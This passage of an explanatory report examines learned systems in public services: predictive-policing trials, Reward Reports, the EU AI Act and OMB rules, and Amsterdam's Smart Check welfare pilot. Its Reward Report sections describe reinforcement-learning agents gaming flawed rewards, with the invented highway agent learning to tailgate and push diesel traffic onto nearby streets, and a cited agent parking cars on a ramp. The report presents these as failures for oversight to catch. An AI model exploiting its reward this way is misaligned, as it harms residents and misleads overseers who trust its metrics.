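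A later trial in Pittsburgh had better results. Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, forecast hot spots throughout the city but gave police only those in half of each zone, switching halves every week. Hot spots given to police had 24 fewer serious violent crimes over the year than those withheld, a reduction of 25.3 per cent. The reduction was 39.7 per cent for African-American and other non-white victims. Only foot patrols had a significant effect, and the team found no sign that the patrols led to excessive arrests.

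This benefit is a reason not to treat every forecast-based patrol as harmful. But the trial tested extra patrols at forecast hot spots, so it doesn't show whether a sophisticated algorithm works better than a simple one. A 12-month average was the most accurate of the ten forecasting methods the team considered for places with persistent crime. The police also had a policy of engaging with residents and avoiding aggressive enforcement, and Fitzpatrick and colleagues say the results depend critically on that approach.

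### Who was arrested

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) used the Los Angeles trial to check whether the algorithm changed the racial composition of arrests. The table combines their figures for the three divisions.

| | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| Black share of all arrests | 41.0% | 40.6% |
| Latino share of all arrests | 45.2% | 46.0% |
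| White share of all arrests | 13.8% | 13.4% |
| Number of arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Black share of arrests inside the boxes | 48.5% | 55.8% |

(Shares are of Black, Latino and white people arrested. The North Hollywood figures adjust for the different numbers of days.)

Across whole divisions, each racial group's share of arrests was almost identical under the algorithm and the analysts' maps. This is useful evidence against the claim that the software made arrests more biased than the maps did. Inside the boxes, arrests nearly doubled with the algorithm. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm choosing boxes with more crime, and arrests per reported crime were similar or lower. The Black share of arrests in the boxes was seven percentage points higher with the algorithm. Their test, which compared the two methods within each division, found no significant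 difference (p = 0.40). But with so few arrests, the margin of error is roughly nine points either way, so the trial could have missed a substantial change.

The study could not show whether arrests were fair to begin with. If analysts and the algorithm both sent too many officers to Black neighbourhoods, their arrest figures would still match. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest.

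The design was also unsuited to detecting a feedback loop. The algorithm and the analysts used the same police records, which included what officers found on both kinds of day. If the algorithm's patrols distorted those records, they would have distorted the analysts' maps too, so the comparison would have hidden at least part of the effect. A better test would give separate districts their own forecasting systems for several years and compare the forecasts with surveys of crime victims.

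For burglary, the feedback might work in the opposite direction. Patrols that deter burglars leave fewer burglaries to record, so the program may move officers away from a place because their patrols worked. Mohler and colleagues say their model does not account for the effect of police intervention. In practice, the model's boxes moved slowly. In Southwest, 62 per cent of them were in the same place 30 days later, compared with 3 per cent of the analyst's. The same residents could therefore see extra patrols for months, while the program learned little from patrols elsewhere.

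### From hot spots to suspicious drivers

Lum and Isaac simulated PredPol's forecasts because they did not have real ones. The Markup (2021) later audited actual predictions and found that they fell disproportionately on Black, Latino and low-income neighbourhoods. Such an audit can show who bears the burden of extra patrols, but not how much of the difference reflects crime rather than reporting or past policing.

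Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, but police forecasting has continued in other forms. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, describes a US Border Patrol program that analyses licence plate reader data and flags drivers whose routes look suspicious. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page cited a report by the news site 404 Media that Border Patrol units also analyse people's financial activity and pass the results to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime.

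Neither account describes the system as RL, but stops can create the same gap in the data. Suppose officers find drugs in 3 of every 100 flagged cars they search. Without knowing the rate among other cars, nobody can tell whether the flag is better than chance. Searching random drivers would provide an estimate of that rate, but it would mean searching innocent people just to collect data. Exploration is therefore much harder to justify here than at the Greek border, where it meant a medical test.

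### Kitchens, potholes and fire alarms

Other public services have this problem to different degrees, depending on what they can observe without sending anyone.

| Service | What the city sees without a visit | Risk of a feedback loop |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant or housing inspections | Complaints, but few hidden violations | High |
| Road repairs based on complaints | Potholes that residents report | Moderate, if good service encourages more reports |
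| Fire engines | Most serious fires, because people call | Low |
| Traffic signals | Queues on every road with a working detector | Low |
| Sea walls | Sea level, from tide gauges | Very low |

Correcting for frequent visits is not always enough when a city bases repairs on complaints. Suppose two districts have 100 potholes each, and residents report 60 in one and 20 in the other. The first district appears to have three times as many potholes even before the city sends a crew. Reweighting the crews' visits does not remove this bias, because residents of the two districts report potholes at different rates. The city could instead drive a survey vehicle down a random sample of streets in both districts.

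Inspections are the easiest case to fix. A city that makes 1,000 restaurant inspections a year could choose 900 by forecast and 100 at random from all its restaurants. If the random visits find serious violations in 8 per cent of kitchens and the targeted ones in 24 per cent, the forecast is useful. If both find 8 per cent, the city can stop paying for it. The random visits also provide data on kitchens that the forecast would not have selected, though they take inspectors' time and inconvenience some restaurants.

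## Documentation, law and public review of learned policies

Random inspections can show a city that its forecasts have stopped working, but someone must then record the result and have the authority to act on it. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document for this purpose, which states what a learning system optimises and why, and tracks what happens once the system is in use. European and US rules now call for some of the same information, although the main European duties don't apply until December 2027. Amsterdam did much of this voluntarily when it built an algorithm to screen welfare applications, which it tested on real applicants in 2023 and then dropped.

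### What a Reward Report records

Older formats such as model cards describe a model at one moment, while a Reward Report also covers how the system and its surroundings change. It records the organisation responsible, the reasons a learned policy is better than a hand-written rule, and the source of the reward. It lists known failures, the people affected and how they can contest a decision. It also includes a review schedule, the events that should trigger an early review, and a changelog with the reason for each revision.

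The report separates performance metrics, which are part of the reward, from oversight metrics, which people watch but which aren't part of the reward. In the single-crossing example, the number of waiting cars would be a performance metric and the longest wait an oversight metric. The agent would still leave the side-street driver waiting, but an engineer reading the report would see the long wait.

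### Diesel vehicles at a highway exit

Gilbert and colleagues illustrate the format with an invented deployment at a highway exit in Oakland, California. An agent recommends speeds and lanes to connected self-driving cars, which smooth the traffic around them. The state transport department, Caltrans, runs the system and meets officials from Oakland and Berkeley every six weeks. In simplified form, the reward at each step is:

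25 − |25 − traffic speed| − 0.1 × (total shortfall in following gaps)

Speed is in metres per second, and a guided car has a shortfall if it follows the vehicle ahead by less than one second. Suppose traffic moves at 20 metres per second and ten guided cars each follow by half a second. The reward is 25 − 5 − 0.5 = 19.5. If the cars drop back to a safe gap and traffic slows to 19 metres per second, the reward falls to 19. The agent will therefore learn to tailgate unless it predicts a crash. Anyone who reads the formula in the report can find this flaw before the system goes live.

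The changelog tells the rest of the story.

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | The team has tested the system only in simulation. |
| 1 January 2021 | The system goes live, with a review and retraining every six weeks. |
| 14 February | Results fall short of the simulator's predictions. The team lengthens the simulated road from 500 to 800 metres and retrains the agent. |
| 1 April | Caltrans reports that the agent holds up diesel vehicles. Officials start tracking diesel traffic but leave the reward alone, because there are no extra accidents or driver complaints. |
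| 15 May | Diesel traffic at the exit has fallen significantly. Officials change nothing. |
| 12 June | Residents near Emeryville, the next city, complain about diesel vehicles on their streets. Officials call an emergency meeting and set up a task force. |

The report helps officials find and address the sim-to-real gap within about six weeks. It also helps them trace the complaints to the agent. But ten weeks pass between the first sign of the diesel problem and the emergency meeting, and the task force then has up to two more regular meetings to propose a remedy.

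The delay is partly because the metrics cover traffic at the exit but not on the streets where the diesel vehicles went instead. Fewer vehicles at the exit also means less congestion there, which the report counts as an improvement. Emeryville is not represented at the six-weekly meetings, and residents' complaints are not among the events that trigger a review.

Other failures would have been easier to catch. Overseers who track the longest time any vehicle spends in the area would quickly notice an agent that parks cars on a ramp, as the one trained by Pan and colleagues did.

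The deployment is invented, so it illustrates how a report could help but is not evidence that one does. Even this short example contains a mistake that could occur in a real report: the diesel problem first appeared in version 0.3 of the report according to one section, but in version 0.4 according to the changelog. In an earlier white paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), the same group hopes that such reports will eventually form part of a certification process for RL systems. Before making the reports compulsory, a government could ask some agencies to keep them and see whether those agencies find problems sooner.

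### A policy that changes between reviews

Regular reports can miss a slow change. Suppose officials investigate whenever diesel traffic falls by more than 10 per cent since the last report, and each retraining cuts it by 4 per cent. No single report triggers an investigation, but after eight rounds, or about a year, diesel traffic is down by 28 per cent. If officials also compared each report with the original traffic level, they would investigate after the third round.

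The agent in the example is retrained only after a meeting, but Gilbert and colleagues expect more systems to learn continuously, which makes review harder. The agent acts every 0.2 seconds, so it makes about 18 million decisions between six-weekly meetings. If it learned from each one, its policy could be different by the time officials discussed it. A city could require the policy to stay fixed between reviews, though this would somewhat reduce performance, or have the software return to the last approved version when an oversight metric crosses a set limit. That limit should be a number, but the example refers only to "significant" shifts, and the agencies have to agree on what that means.

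### What European law covers

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies systems mainly by their use, so it makes little difference whether a system uses RL. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, and granting, reducing or reclaiming them. They also include serving as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic, and assessing the health risk posed by a person entering the EU. Because of that last use, Greece would probably have to treat Eva as high-risk if it introduced the system under these rules.

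The list does not include land-use planning, flood defence or the setting of tax rates. Fewer duties may therefore apply to an agent that redraws a neighbourhood than to a program that sorts benefit applications, even though the plan could affect more people for longer.

For traffic signals, much depends on what counts as a "safety component". A city with a separate unit that blocks conflicting greens could argue that only this unit protects safety and that the learned controller merely reduces delay. But the 2024 definition includes components whose failure endangers people, which might cover a controller that gives pedestrians too little time to cross. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists a narrower definition that applies from August 2028, which could change the answer.

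Four of the Act's requirements matter most for a learned policy:

- Article 9 requires testing before use, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance.
- Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be made aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.
- Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs create feedback loops, like the one in the policing example.
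- Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but not for changes that the developer specified and documented at the first one.

The last rule makes something like a Reward Report valuable to developers as well as the public. A developer could specify in advance that a signal controller will retrain every six weeks within stated limits, but probably not what it will learn, so regulators will have to decide how precisely developers must describe this.

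These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect a few days earlier. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the obligations for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027. Until then, a European city can introduce a learned system for benefits or traffic without meeting them, although data protection and discrimination law already apply.

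### The rules for US federal agencies

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), sets rules for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their likely impact, monitor them for harm and train the staff who use them. They must stop using a system that doesn't comply unless they obtain a waiver, which they have to disclose.

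The deadline was 3 April 2026. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and found that some, including NASA and the Labor Department, had met the requirements. Others had reclassified some of their systems, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Reclassification may be correct, but it is the easiest way to comply, so agencies ought to publish their reasons for it. The memorandum doesn't bind cities, which run most of the traffic signals and police patrols that these systems would control.

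### How Amsterdam tried to build a fair system

Amsterdam's Smart Check was a supervised model rather than an RL agent, meaning that it learned to predict labels from past examples. It scored each welfare application, and those above 0.56 went to staff who could examine bank records or visit the applicant's home. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more of the applications with errors and save €2.4 million a year.

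The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It chose a type of model that people can inspect and limited the inputs to 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, excluding gender, nationality and age. The city also consulted outside experts and measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which few governments do before introducing an algorithm.

To test for bias, the city had to choose a definition of fairness. The table shows the first version's results under four definitions, as reported in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. A flag is "wrong" if the application did not need investigating.

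| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and against Dutch applicants by the fourth. When groups differ in how many applications need investigating, a model generally cannot equalise all these measures at once.

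The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This aim is reasonable, but the measure understates the gap for people whose applications were in order. Non-Dutch applicants were 29 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged according to the city's measure, and 70 per cent more likely according to the third.

The city then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had needed investigating, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. It did the reverse among cases that had not needed investigating. This nearly closed the gap between the two groups on the chosen measure, but it widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct.

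### What happened in the pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. The bias reversed. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

Lighthouse Reports offers a good explanation for the extra investigations. More than half the training cases had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A higher threshold could have corrected the excess, but the difference in rates would not explain why the bias changed direction.

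Chance may explain some of the change. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women. Women would have been wrongly flagged 22 per cent more often, but the gap would be 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. Testing four times as many applications would have halved the margin of error, but it would also have exposed the extra applicants to the risk of needless investigations.

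In November 2023 the city stopped the pilot, after spending an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for consultants. The city returned to screening by caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Stopping was defensible, since the model had failed at its main task as well as on fairness. But it left the caseworkers' bias in place, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on it.

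Amsterdam describes its algorithms in a public register, the Algorithm Register. Its *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, correctly marks Smart Check as out of use but still includes claims that the pilot contradicted: that the model treats most groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff do. A one-sentence changelog entry would have corrected this. Bits of Freedom (2025), a digital rights group, reviewed the ten largest Dutch municipalities and found that their public information on algorithms was inadequate.

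### The council that said no

The city also presented Smart Check to its Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included benefit recipients and their advocates. The council's comments led the city to use fewer characteristics and drop age. In March 2022, before the first bias results, the council asked the city to abandon the project. It argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

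A calculation supports the point about proportion. Out of 1,000 applications, 30 would be fraudulent. A model that caught 80 per cent of these and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the rest would flag 24 fraudulent applications and 97 honest ones. The city could reply that Smart Check looked for serious errors as well as fraud, and that caseworkers also flag innocent people. The city found nothing wrong in more than half of the applications it investigated.

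The Participation Council had no power to stop the project, and the city went ahead. Elected city councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. De Koning thought the Participation Council would never have approved the project because its members feared another scandal. That may be true, but they had reason to fear one, because a national algorithm had helped to wrongly accuse nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. By the city's own measures, the Participation Council's prediction proved more reliable than the model's internal tests, which had shown a 20 per cent improvement in accuracy.

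### Is human approval enough?

Developers often answer worries about a learned policy by saying that a person will approve its output, as in the planner-led workflow for neighbourhood layouts. In Smart Check, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the decision. The city also trained staff to resist automation bias.

These checks could keep an applicant from losing benefits because of a score alone, but they could not easily reveal bias. If the model wrongly flags 10 per cent of men and 12.2 per cent of women, an employee who sees the results for 100 of each will find about 10 wrong flags among the men and 12 among the women. Noticing that difference would require adding up many more cases. Staff who mostly review flagged applications also learn little about the ones the model missed.

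People may also defer to an algorithm's recommendations. Gilbert and colleagues cite an experiment on choosing antidepressants, in which doctors were more likely to follow an incorrect recommendation if it came with a paragraph of reasoning. Explanations could likewise make city reviewers more likely to accept a bad plan. However, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff at a child-welfare hotline who sometimes saw miscalculated risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even when overriding a score required a supervisor's approval.

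The hotline staff had information about each family that did not depend on the score. A planner who knows the neighbourhood may have similar information, but one who sees only a map and a high score does not. Speed also limits human review. A signal controller that acts every five seconds makes 17,280 decisions a day at one junction, so a person can approve its rules and limits but not each green light. The controller therefore needs safety rules beneath it.

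A city can test whether its reviewers catch errors. It could add 20 plans with known faults, such as a clinic cut off by a railway, to those its planners review. If the planners approve 12 of the 20, their approval offers little protection. If they reject 19, it is a safeguard against that kind of fault, though not against harms that appear only across many decisions.

### Should residents set the weights?

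Weights like those the Shanghai panel revised set how much one benefit counts relative to another, and engineers have no special authority on that question. Residents have a better claim to decide it, since they live with the result and may know about drawbacks that the designers missed. Involving them also has a practical purpose, because such systems work only "when people buy into them", according to Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist quoted by the Pulitzer Center.

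One objection to letting residents vote on the weights is that a majority could choose weights that leave a minority, such as drivers on side streets, worse off. Those who take part may also be unrepresentative; in Amsterdam, 15 council members spoke for around 35,000 welfare recipients. Legal rights and minimum standards, such as a maximum wait at every crossing, should therefore limit any vote on weights.

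Weights are also hard to interpret. In the highway example, the weight of 0.1 on following gaps looks small, but its effect is unclear until someone calculates that the agent will accept tailgating to gain one metre per second. A resident could vote to double the weight without knowing that the agent would still be indifferent between tailgating and a safe gap.

An agent that maximises a weighted sum of scores cannot reach some compromises, whatever the weights. Suppose there are three possible street plans. The first scores 10 for drivers and 0 for pedestrians, the second scores 0 for drivers and 10 for pedestrians, and the third scores 4 for each. If the weights add up to 1, the third plan always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5. The agent will therefore never choose the third plan, even though it is each group's second choice and the most likely result of a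 negotiation.

As with pandemic policies, it would usually be better to offer residents several finished plans and show how long different people would wait or how far they would walk under each. Residents could say which outcomes they prefer or refuse to accept, and elected councillors could make the final choice and be accountable for it. This takes longer than a survey about weights, but a city that redraws a neighbourhood once in decades has the time.

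Even this would not have satisfied the Participation Council, which objected to using the system at all. Changing the weights cannot address that objection, so residents need a say before a city chooses the task as well as after. Amsterdam has since replaced the council, though its published decision does not connect the reasons to Smart Check. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025) reserves at least six of up to twelve seats on the new advisory council for clients or their representatives. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city and opposed Smart Check, has suggested using an algorithm instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.
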